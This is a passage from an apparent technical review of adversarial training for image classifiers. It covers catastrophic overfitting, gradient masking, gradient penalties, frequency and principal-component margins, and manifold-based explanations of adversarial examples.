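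| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Single-step training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD training. On a small MNIST network, Wong and colleagues also measured robustness with an exact solver, whose results misleading gradients cannot affect. At ε = 0.1, the solver confirmed robustness for 96.8% of test images after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

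In both failures in the table, robustness to PGD rose early in training and then suddenly dropped to zero, which Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. When they stopped training before the drop, the network trained without a random start kept 38.9% robust accuracy, so training against even the crudest version of the attack produces robustness for a while.

### Why single-step training collapses

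A single step finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear inside the box, because the gradient then points the same way everywhere. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measured how close the loss is to linear by computing the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. When a ResNet-18 collapsed, around the 23rd pass through the data, this cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

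Suppose the loss is 0.2 at an image, 0.5 halfway along the FGSM step and 0.9 at the end. Training lowers the loss only at the end of the step, so it could produce a network where the three values are 0.1, 3.0 and 0.1. FGSM would miss the peak, but PGD, which takes smaller steps, could find it. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports this kind of change, in which a new decision boundary forms along the direction of the attack and small perturbations then fool the network more often than large ones.

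Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by exposing the network to perturbations from all over the box instead of only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner during training. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so variety was not the reason. They pointed out that a random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. A random start followed by a step of 10/255 gives perturbations about as long as those from a plain step of 7/255. Training with the plain step gave 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start. Random starts only postponed the collapse of training, which still happened at ε = 10/255.

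Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse without a deep network, using a single layer of four filters. One of the filters had become a Laplace filter, which detects edges. A simple Laplace filter multiplies a pixel by 4 and subtracts its four neighbours. On a patch of uniform grey it returns zero, but random noise of up to 10 levels per pixel typically shifts its output by about 26 levels. Noise this small switched the filter's ReLU units on and off, which changed the gradient. When they set this filter to zero, the cosine rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

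Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises differences in direction between the gradients at the image and at the random point. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255, using about three times as much compute as plain FGSM training. This is good evidence that the loss of linearity causes the collapse, because restoring linearity prevents it. *SORA* (2026) describes other remedies, including stronger random noise and step sizes that adapt during training.

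### Energy and drifting weights

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies abnormal adversarial examples, which are training examples on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few of them appear before the collapse, and penalizing them prevents it.

*Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025) examines these examples using a quantity called energy. The energy of an image x is E(x) = −log Σ exp(fₖ(x)), where fₖ(x) is the network's score for class k before the scores become probabilities. Higher scores mean lower energy. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 give an energy of about −5.0, and scores of 12, 2 and 0 give about −12.0. The cross-entropy loss is −f_y(x) − E(x), where y is the correct class.

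Before the collapse, clean and attacked images had similar energies. Once it began, clean images had much higher energy than attacked ones, so the network was producing larger scores for images with the FGSM perturbation. This is consistent with the network having adapted to that specific attack.

Mirza and colleagues also argued that the number of abnormal examples does not trigger the collapse. Plain single-step training and training with the penalty against abnormal examples produced nearly the same number for most of training, but only plain single-step training collapsed. Just before it did, its abnormal examples moved to higher energies and losses. Even this shift isn't enough to cause collapse, because some methods that attack a different loss produce many high-energy abnormal examples without collapsing. Mirza and colleagues concluded that the examples are a symptom of a distorted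 decision boundary. Their energy gap detects the distortion well but does not explain why training distorts the boundary.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that the network forgets features that several classes share. The paper's measure of these features falls sharply after the collapse, but the collapse could equally have caused that drop.

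Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during FGSM training and kept a running average of earlier weights. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to those saved after the drop. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robust accuracy lost 69–77% of its value. The single-step loss is therefore nearly the same for a robust network as for a fragile one.

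Pan's method resets the weights to their average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. Combined with penalties on the difference between clean and attacked scores, it prevented the collapse in every run. On CIFAR-100, it reached 27.15% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than the multi-step method used for comparison. Resets did not prevent the collapse in plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift too. This suggests that the drift in plain training has a consistent direction and is not purely random, so the flat training loss can't be the whole explanation.

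### How gradient masking imitates robustness

The collapsed networks are a clear case of gradient masking. As Pan's network collapsed, its accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD fooled it on most images. Someone testing only with the three-step attack would have thought training was going very well.

Masking can also occur without sharp curvature, as in the overconfident networks of Tsilivis and colleagues, whose loss was nearly flat. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports what seem to be such cases in an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. PGD failed on 0.25% of the images. The average gradient norm was 0.03 on those images and about 3,000 on the images where PGD succeeded. AutoAttack, which also uses losses that do not flatten in this way, fooled the network on every image.

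A measurement of robustness should pass several simple checks. A larger perturbation budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so increasing the budget should never make an attack less successful, and with an unlimited budget accuracy should fall to zero. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. An attack that uses no gradients should not beat one that uses them. If any of these checks fail, the attack is probably missing perturbations that would fool the classifier.

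In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner adapted the attack to each defence. For example, if part of a defence had no useful gradient, they replaced that part with a smooth approximation when computing the attack. Wong and colleagues list this paper among those that began to defeat many proposed defences, and note that PGD training remained robust.

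### Penalties on the gradient

If the loss is nearly linear inside the box, training doesn't need an attack at all. To first order, the worst loss in an l-infinity box is

L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁,

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Penalising the gradient's norm at clean images should therefore have nearly the same effect as adversarial training. For a linear score, this gives the dual-norm penalty on the weights.

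*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reports that a gradient penalty was competitive with adversarial training, although earlier gradient penalties had not been. According to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, theirs was the first such penalty to come close to adversarial training on ImageNet. They trained a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, starting from weights from standard training, and tested it with AutoAttack.

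| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Three-step PGD | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

Training with the penalty gave 92% of the robustness of PGD training at ε = 4/255 with about 63% of the computation, and the network never trained on an attacked image. The network's accuracy fell towards zero as the attacker's budget grew, as it should if the robustness is real.

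The result depends on the activation functions. In a ResNet-50 with ReLU units, the penalty gave only 6.8% robust accuracy, compared with 31.6% for adversarial training. When the researchers replaced the ReLUs with GELUs, a smooth alternative, the figures were 30.0% and 32.6%. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its scores change slope abruptly at kinks, and the slope at an image gives no information about a kink a short distance away. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues add that the kinks make the penalty hard to minimise by gradient descent, and clean accuracy in the ReLU network did fall to 16.9%. These problems with ReLUs probably explain part of why earlier work with gradient penalties gave disappointing results.

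### Curvature, linearity and the operator norm

The first-order formula leaves out the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 and a curvature (second derivative) of 20 along some direction. Over a distance of 0.025, the slope adds 0.025 to the loss and the curvature adds 0.006. Over a distance of 0.1, each adds 0.1. An approximation based only on the gradient should therefore get worse as ε grows. In the Swin Transformer, the penalty fell short of PGD training by 0.4 points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. The PGD network was trained at 4/255, so the comparison at smaller budgets may understate the penalty's shortfall.

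Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019) penalised curvature in the direction of the FGSM step. Qin and colleagues (2019) searched the ball for the point where the loss differs most from its linear approximation and penalised the difference there. This search needs several gradient steps, so it takes about as much computation as PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion judge that neither approach gave more robustness than well-tuned adversarial training. They trained a network against two-step PGD that was more robust than networks trained using Qin and colleagues' method with the same number of steps.

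Roth and colleagues (2020) related adversarial training to a penalty on the operator norm of J, the matrix of derivatives of the network's scores with respect to its inputs. The operator norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. If the network is linear inside an l2 ball of radius ε, a perturbation δ changes the scores by Jδ, and the largest possible change is ε times the operator norm of J. An attacker can find the perturbation that causes it by repeatedly multiplying δ by JᵀJ and rescaling it to length ε. If J stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, each round increases the first component ninefold relative to the second. After three rounds, a perturbation that began with equal components points almost entirely along the first direction.

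Unlike ordinary weight decay, this penalty varies from image to image. J depends on which units are active for an image, so the penalty falls on the directions that change the scores near that image, and weights with no effect there do not contribute.

### Which parts of PGD matter

Adversarial training can work without PGD's random start or its perturbations from inside the box. In a smooth network, it can even work without perturbed images, though robustness falls by a few points. But every substitute that came close to PGD used the gradient of the current network. Random noise does not use this gradient, so in thousands of dimensions it misses almost all the perturbations that matter.

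A single-step attack is also reliable only if the gradient at its starting point approximates the loss throughout the ε-ball. PGD handles curvature by recomputing the gradient after each small step. A single-step method has to keep the loss close to linear or use a smaller perturbation. Otherwise, training can produce a network that resists only the single-step attack it was trained on. Taking several steps helps prevent this, and it matters more as ε grows.

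The success of gradient penalties supports the view that adversarial training acts as a penalty, but it is also consistent with the low-variance explanation. To use a direction along which the classes lie close together, a network needs a steep gradient, just as a linear model needs a large weight, and a gradient penalty discourages steep gradients. The rise in clean accuracy during the collapse Pan reported also fits the low-variance explanation, since a network could again use predictive but fragile directions once the attack had stopped working.

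One result suggests that the gradient's direction matters as well as its size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer so that its gradients lined up with the edges in each image, without penalising their norm. It reached 35.0% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, more than 60% of what PGD training achieved. Unless the gradients also shrank as a side effect, their overall size alone cannot explain this robustness.

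## Margins measured by frequency and by principal component

The low-variance explanation predicts that adversarial training increases the margin most along the directions in which photographs vary least. These directions carry the fine detail in an image.

### Why fine detail has low variance

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Suppose two neighbours each have a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. The variance is then 1.95 along the direction (0.71, 0.71), which is their shared brightness, but only 0.05 along (0.71, −0.71), which is their difference. Across a whole image, patterns that change slowly from pixel to pixel vary much more between photographs than patterns that alternate quickly.

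Principal component analysis finds uncorrelated directions in a dataset and ranks them from most variance to least. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of fixed cosine waves, from broad gradients of light (low frequencies) to patterns that flip at every pixel (high frequencies). Both methods only rotate the axes, so the l2 length of a perturbation stays the same. For natural images, the high frequencies roughly correspond to the late principal components.

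Both methods measure the variance over all images, whereas the Gaussian model used the variance within each class. For two equally common classes with centres at +m and −m along a direction, the total variance is the variance within a class plus m². If the total variance is 0.0001, the class centres are therefore at most 0.01 from the midpoint, and an attacker can easily move an image from one side to the other. In the parallel pancakes example, each class is narrow along the direction that separates them, but the classes are far apart, so that direction has a large total variance and would not count as low-variance here.

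Low-variance directions of photographs help predict the label. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, projected CIFAR-10 images onto directions that hold a tiny share of the variance. Standard classifiers could still learn from the projections, but the images vary too little along these directions for a robust classifier to use them. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes a 2017 study in which removing the low-variance components from the inputs forced attackers to use considerably larger perturbations.

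### How to measure a margin inside a subspace

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured the distance from the data to trained networks' decision boundaries in different frequency bands. They define an image's margin in a subspace as the l2 length of the shortest perturbation within that subspace that changes the network's predicted class.

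For a linear classifier with no offset, this margin is |w·x| divided by the length of the part of w that lies in the subspace. The classifier x₁ + 4x₂ from the PGD example has a score of 2.2 at the point (1, 0.3). Its margin is 2.2 along the first axis, 0.55 along the second, and 0.53 if the perturbation can use both. A small margin along a direction therefore means that the classifier relies heavily on that direction.

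Networks have no such formula, so the researchers used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the boundary by a flat surface and steps towards it. They restricted every step to the chosen subspace. The result can overestimate the true margin, since a better search might find a shorter perturbation.

The researchers measured margins in blocks of neighbouring DCT frequencies rather than in random subspaces. A random subspace contains a little of every direction, so all random subspaces of the same size give similar margins. When they tried a random basis on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they saw no differences in margin between subspaces.

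The first test of the method used synthetic points in 100 dimensions, where one direction determined the class and the other 99 contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers classified all test points correctly. Its median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction, 12.4 in the subspace spanned by the other 99, and 102 in a three-dimensional subspace of the noise. Margins in the noise directions stay finite because a network trained on 10,000 points always picks up some accidental correlations.

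### Standard networks on ordinary, flipped and filtered images

On MNIST and ImageNet, standard networks had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the margins were similar across the spectrum, so those networks relied on high frequencies about as much as on low ones. These results fit poorly with a simple version of the low-variance explanation, in which standard networks should be easiest to fool through high frequencies.

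To test whether the data or the architecture causes this pattern, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. The swapped images look like noise to a person, but the networks learned them well. ResNet-50 reached 68.1% accuracy on swapped ImageNet, compared with 76.2% on the original, even though its training was cut short. The margins also swapped on MNIST and ImageNet, though not exactly. The networks had therefore adapted to the frequencies that carry information in the images, and had no fixed bias toward low frequencies.

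The researchers also removed all but the lowest quarter of the frequencies from CIFAR-10 images. A DenseNet-121 trained on these blurred images had very large margins at high frequencies, and it still classified 89.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 93.0% for a network trained on ordinary photographs. But the network trained on ordinary photographs classified only 27.5% of the blurred ones correctly. It depended heavily on high frequencies, even though they improved accuracy on ordinary photographs by only about three percentage points.

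This dependence is easy to undo. A few more passes of training on blurred images raised the ordinary network's margins at high frequencies. In a related experiment, a network trained on a mixture of low-frequency and high-frequency copies of the images classified 57.3% of the high-frequency test copies correctly. After 30 more passes through the low-frequency copies alone, that accuracy fell to 10.0%, no better than guessing. The network lost those boundaries even though keeping them would not have hurt its accuracy on the low-frequency copies. Adding the high-frequency copies back to the training data brought accuracy on them back up to 59.1%.

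On MNIST, standard training also leaves some predictive low-variance directions unused. A ResNet-18 reached 98.7% accuracy with the lowest quarter of the frequencies removed, compared with 99.5% on complete digits, yet networks trained on complete digits had large margins at high frequencies. The Gaussian learner would have combined the information in low and high frequencies. One likely reason is that a gradient step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its input, so a network can fit the digits using low frequencies before its weights on the faint high ones have grown much.

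### A small shift that changes the whole boundary

A second synthetic dataset shows how sensitive this choice can be. Along one direction, the classes lie at +ε and −ε, so a straight boundary can separate them. Along a second direction, the points lie at twelve positions 10 units apart, and the class alternates from one to the next. The remaining 98 directions contain noise. A network can classify every point using either of the first two directions alone, but the alternating pattern needs many boundaries.

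When ε was below 0.2, the network learned the alternating pattern and barely used the simpler direction. When ε was above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the straight boundary. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases, and other random starting weights gave the same result. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training tends to produce boundaries that leave all the points of a class in one connected region, but can find such a boundary only if the gap is wide enough.

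The alternating pattern allows a margin of up to 5, while the straight boundary allows only ε. If ε is 0.6, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could shrink the gap to 0.1. The network no longer uses a gap that small, so the attack could push the network towards the more robust pattern. This fits the Gaussian model, in which a direction stops being useful once the attacker's budget approaches the separation. But the researchers moved the points only once and ran standard training, so they did not test whether an attacker who responds to the network at each step has the same effect.

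### Where the margins grow and where the perturbations go

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then measured the margins of networks trained adversarially with l2 PGD. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1, their DenseNet-121 had 82.9% clean accuracy and 54.9% robust accuracy. Margins were larger than in standard networks, and on all three datasets they grew most at high frequencies, as the low-variance explanation predicts.

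Surprisingly, the perturbations that produced this growth had nearly all of their energy (squared length) at low frequencies throughout training on CIFAR-10. On a version of CIFAR-10 with low and high frequencies swapped, the energy moved to the high frequencies and the margins swapped as well. The perturbations thus follow the directions in which the data vary most, whatever their frequency.

On CIFAR-10, the margins grew most in directions where the perturbations were very small. This suggests that adversarial training doesn't work by hiding faint features in noise, which would require perturbations with a lot of energy at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues concluded that small shifts along some directions can make a network ignore orthogonal directions, as in their synthetic dataset. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, a thesis by one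 of the same researchers, also argues that adversarial training exploits a network's tendency to ignore directions that do not help it tell classes apart. The synthetic example only partly supports this, because shrinking the gap along the simple direction made the network ignore that same direction and build boundaries along the other one.

### What the Gaussian model predicts about the perturbations

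The two versions of the Gaussian model predict that perturbations will be largest in different directions. In Theorem 2 of Ilyas and colleagues, the attacker makes each point look improbable under its own class, and the mean squared perturbation along a direction is 1/(λ²s), where s is the learned variance. The perturbation is largest where the variance is smallest, which is why 83% of the budget went to the narrow direction in the earlier example. The CIFAR-10 measurements contradict this version.

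An attacker who aims for classification errors instead closes the gap between the classes along low-variance directions, as in the worked example, which takes very little energy because the gap there is tiny. If the class centre is at distance m from the midpoint along a direction of variance σ, the best attack moves the centre by τm/(σ + τ), where τ is the constant that Kumano's formula adds to every variance.

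Suppose three directions have variances of 100, 1 and 0.01, and each separates the classes by the same number of standard deviations, so that m is 10, 1 and 0.1. With τ = 1, which corresponds to a budget of ε = 0.52, the model gives the following values, with margins calculated for a point at its class centre.

| Variance | Share of the attack's energy | Gap closed by the attack | Margin, standard training | Margin, adversarial training |
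|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 1% | 30 | 15 |
| 1 | 93% | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 99% | 0.3 | 15 |

The margin grows fiftyfold in the direction of lowest variance, although only 4% of the attack's energy is in that direction. The share is even smaller at the start of training, because the first gradient step from zero weights makes the weights proportional to the class centres, which puts 99% of the first attack's energy in the direction of highest variance.

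A version of the low-variance explanation therefore still stands. The attacker can use a small perturbation to cancel what the network would gain from a low-variance direction, so the network never comes to rely on that direction. On this account, we should expect perturbations to have little high-frequency energy when a network has stopped using high frequencies. The model still fits only roughly, because its margin shrinks in the direction of highest variance, whereas the networks' margins were larger overall after adversarial training.

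On ImageNet, the standard network's margins at high frequencies already far exceeded the training perturbations, so a perturbation of that size within a single high-frequency block could not have changed its prediction. High-frequency changes could still have contributed to an attack across many blocks. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 784 blocks of 8 by 8 frequencies, and if a linear classifier had the same margin in every block, its overall margin would be 28 times smaller. But the smallest margins limit the overall margin most, and those were in the low-frequency blocks. The growth in margins at high frequencies may therefore account for little of the ImageNet network's robustness, even though it was the largest change.

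One could test the two accounts by excluding high frequencies from the training attack. If the margins at high frequencies still grew, changes along other directions must have caused the growth, but if they no longer grew, the possibility of a high-frequency attack must have mattered.

### Which principal components attackers use

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) measures how the perturbations that fool standard networks are distributed across principal components. It covers twelve convolutional networks, three for each of four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each network, Mouton used DeepFool to find the nearest boundary point for 10,000 images, then measured the size of each perturbation along every principal component and calculated each component's share of the total.

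The top components, which together explain 70% of the variance in the images, received less than about 1% of the perturbation. The middle components, which explain the next 29%, received the most per component. The last components, which explain the remaining 1%, each received little, but they are so numerous that their combined share was usually 40% to 80%. These shares are based on the sum of absolute sizes, which gives many small changes more weight than energy, the sum of squares, does. If 2,000 late components each change by 1 and 100 middle ones by 5, the late ones account for 80% of the summed sizes but only 44% of the energy.

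The Gaussian model with unlimited data does not easily explain the peak in the middle. If every direction separates the classes equally well relative to its spread, standard training should give the largest weights to the very last components, and the largest perturbations should fall there too. A positive τ moves the peak to the components whose variance is close to τ. Standard training may act as if τ were positive, because the weights on very faint inputs grow slowly. Alternatively, the last components may be mostly noise that does not help predict the class. In either case, "low variance" has to mean low relative to the components that carry most of a picture, since the directions with the very lowest variance matter less individually.

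Mouton also measured margins within the top components only. On a benchmark for predicting which networks will be most accurate on new images, these margins scored 28.1, compared with 5.7 for ordinary margins. The boundary's position along the other components is therefore a weak predictor of clean accuracy, which is consistent with fragile and robust networks both classifying ordinary photographs well.

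However, *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) reports that on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the weights of adversarially trained networks were less aligned with the top principal components than those of standard networks. If robust networks simply shifted their weight to high-variance directions, they should be more aligned. But the measure is an inner product between components and weights, so smaller weights also reduce it. Robust digit classifiers may also work differently. For example, each thresholding filter in the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues responds to a single pixel, and therefore to all frequencies equally, so the filters' robustness does not come from avoiding high frequencies.

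### Weighting the training attack by variance

Alongside their theory, Tanner and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training linear classifiers and changing how far the attacker could move an image along each principal component during training. The classifiers separated two CIFAR-10 classes using the first 2,500 components, and odd-numbered from even-numbered Fashion-MNIST classes using the first 500.

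They first trained without an attack and ranked the components by how much each contributed to correct scores. On CIFAR-10, the clean error was 22.25%. An attack confined to the components they judged robust raised it to 22.30%, while an attack confined to the rest raised it to 26.45%, the same as an attack on all components. They chose the cutoff by hand so that the non-robust components would explain most of the damage, so this result mainly confirms that such a split exists.

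They then ran adversarial training with three attacks. The uniform attack treated all principal components equally, the variance-weighted attack allowed larger changes where the variance was high, and the inverse attack allowed larger changes where it was low. Clean error on CIFAR-10 was 19.5% with the uniform attack, 19.7% with the inverse attack and 22.1% with the variance-weighted attack. On Fashion-MNIST, all three clean errors were between 3.91% and 3.95%. Considering robustness as well, they judged the uniform and inverse attacks effective and the variance-weighted attack worse.

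The low-variance explanation predicts this, since an attack that follows the variance can barely perturb the low-variance directions. The result also suggests that the threat of an attack along those directions matters, at least for linear classifiers. The clean errors, however, do not match the theory of Tanner and colleagues, which predicts that protecting low-variance features more strongly raises clean error when data are plentiful. With only 10,000 training images for 2,500 components, the attack may have helped by keeping the classifier from fitting noise in the low-variance components.

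### Fourier measurements and newer architectures

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied which frequencies make an attack succeed. They took adversarial images made with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, removed the frequencies above a cutoff, then gradually raised the cutoff. Standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 classified up to about 40% of the filtered images correctly, but accuracy fell to zero as the higher frequencies returned. Low frequencies alone had nearly the same effect in attacked images as in clean ones, so the attack depended on the middle and high frequencies.

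Chen and colleagues found no such collapse in two adversarially trained convolutional networks, where the damage came from low and middle frequencies. Swapping frequency bands between clean and attacked images led to the same conclusion. Attacks on robust networks also contained less high-frequency energy than attacks on standard ones. Despite the different attack norm, these results agree with the DCT margins on CIFAR-10 in showing that attackers have to change broader patterns once a network stops relying on fine detail.

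Standard vision transformers were vulnerable at low and middle frequencies. With only low frequencies present, their accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports a similar result for models that answer questions about images. PGD confined to low frequencies succeeded 79% of the time at a budget of 8/255, and attacks confined to high frequencies were also highly effective. Fine detail is not the main source of fragility in these architectures, so adversarial training has to do more than suppress high frequencies. The variance explanation could still hold within the low band, where some combinations of broad patterns also vary little, but dividing images by frequency cannot show whether it does.

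In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) describe a network that relies little on high frequencies even without adversarial training. They trained a linear classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model. PGD perturbations against this classifier had little high-frequency content, much like those against an adversarially trained network. The classifier withstood small perturbations better than a standard network did, but it still needed adversarial training to become competitively robust. Relying less on high frequencies therefore brings some robustness on CIFAR-10, but much less than adversarial training does.

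## Perturbations that leave the region where the data lie

Another explanation of fragility concerns directions in which the data do not vary at all, unlike faint details, which vary slightly between photographs and sometimes help predict the class. Training examples do not show a network how to respond to changes in these directions, so its response is arbitrary and an attacker can exploit it. On this account, adversarial training works because the attacked images supply the missing examples.

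Natural images occupy a tiny part of pixel space, since an image with random pixel values nearly always looks like static. Researchers model this region as a data manifold, a usually curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to specify a position on it. A spiral drawn on paper has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the line specifies each point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) give each class its own manifold in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. A perturbation of a photograph is on-manifold if the resulting image could also occur as a photograph, and off-manifold otherwise.

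### A weight that standard training leaves alone

Suppose a linear classifier f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on data whose first input is 10 in the positive class and −10 in the negative class, and whose second input is always 0. A gradient step on the logistic loss changes each weight by a multiple of the corresponding input, so w₂ never changes. If the weights start at (0, 1) and training raises w₁ to 0.4, the score at (10, 0) is 4 and the loss is 0.018, so training has almost stopped. But an attacker can bring the score to zero with a perturbation of length 3.7, mostly along the second input. If w₂ were zero, the attacker would need a perturbation of length 10.

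An l2 attacker with ε = 5 moves the point (10, 0) to about (8.1, −4.6), where the score is −1.4 and the loss is 1.6. Because the second input is now negative, the update on this point lowers w₂. Updates on attacked points from the negative class lower it too. One step of size 0.1 changes the weights from (0.4, 1) to (1.05, 0.63) and moves the boundary to a distance of 8.6 from (10, 0). Standard training with the same step size would take about 3,600 steps to raise w₁ that far, and w₂ would still be 1.

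In the Gaussian model, standard training puts a large weight on a narrow direction because that direction predicts the label, whereas the weight here is left over from initialisation. Removing this leftover weight does not reduce clean accuracy, since it never affects the score of a clean input.

### The proof for two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in a network with m ReLU neurons. The training inputs have d values each but lie in a linear subspace with ℓ directions perpendicular to it. Training changes only the first-layer weights, which start as random Gaussian values with variance 1/d. Each output weight is fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m.

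Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only by adding multiples of training inputs. Every training input lies in the subspace, so the perpendicular part of each neuron's weights stays at its random starting value. By their Theorem 4.1, the perpendicular part of the network's gradient at any point in the subspace then has a length of at least

√(kℓ/(2md))

with high probability, where k is the number of neurons active at that point.

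Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of the 3,072 principal components hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10 images. If the other 2,856 directions had no variance and half the neurons were active, the gradient's norm would be at least 0.48. A score of 4 would then fall to zero within a distance of about 8, if the gradient stayed constant. For comparison, an image with input values of around 1 has a length of 55.

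The gradient might change as neurons switch on and off, so Theorem 5.1 constructs a perturbation that provably changes the classification. For an input classified as positive, its direction is the sum of the leftover weights of all neurons with negative output weights, minus the sum of those of all neurons with positive output weights. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a step in this direction changes each neuron's input mainly through that neuron's own leftover weights. This raises the input to the negative neurons and lowers the input to the positive ones. The direction is the same for every input in a class and is reversed for the other class.

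The theorem's constants are too loose for networks of practical size. It requires the number of unused directions, ℓ, to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), so 2,856 unused directions allow at most eight neurons. For an image with a score of 4, if a quarter of the neurons are active and have negative output weights, the theorem guarantees a successful perturbation of length 188, which is more than three times the length of the image. Melamed and colleagues describe the restriction on width as a limitation of their proof technique.

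They suggest two remedies that don't involve an attack. One is to start with smaller weights. If the standard deviation of the initial weights is 1/(d√2) instead of 1/√d, the perpendicular gradient is at most 1/√d, and the attacker needs a perturbation about as long as the input. For CIFAR-10, this means initial weights 78 times smaller than usual. The other is weight decay, which multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the decay coefficient.

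To test the first remedy, they trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made the networks more robust to unrestricted PGD attacks and to PGD attacks outside the subspace, but had almost no effect on robustness to attacks within it.

The second remedy, weight decay, is a problem for this explanation of why image networks are fragile, because researchers routinely train these networks with weight decay and they are still fragile. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, both common values, weight decay shrinks the leftover weights to 2% of their initial size in 78,000 steps, or about 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

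### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, had earlier proposed a more general account, in which training itself brings the boundary close to the data. The images of two classes can be pictured as red and blue clusters on a horizontal sheet in the middle of a box. When Shamir and colleagues trained a network on data like this, the boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, with shallow dimples that passed just below the clusters of one class and just above those of the other. It did not form the vertical walls one might expect between the clusters.

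They divide training into two phases. Suppose the boundary starts well above the sheet, so everything below it counts as blue. The red clusters are on the wrong side and pull the boundary down, while the blue ones are already correct and have little effect. The boundary therefore moves quickly towards the sheet, which they call clinging. Then it slowly bends around the clusters, which they call dimpling. The network can keep the dimples shallow by making its score change steeply in the vertical direction, but this also lets an attacker cross the boundary with a tiny vertical step. Such a step looks like noise rather than the target class because it is perpendicular to the direction towards any real image.

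On this model, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples. An attack pushes each image through the boundary, and training on the result with the correct label moves the boundary further away. With deeper dimples, the boundary has to turn more sharply between neighbouring clusters, which would make training harder and could lower clean accuracy. Crossing the boundary vertically also takes a larger perturbation relative to moving along the sheet, which would explain why attacks on robust networks look more like the target class.

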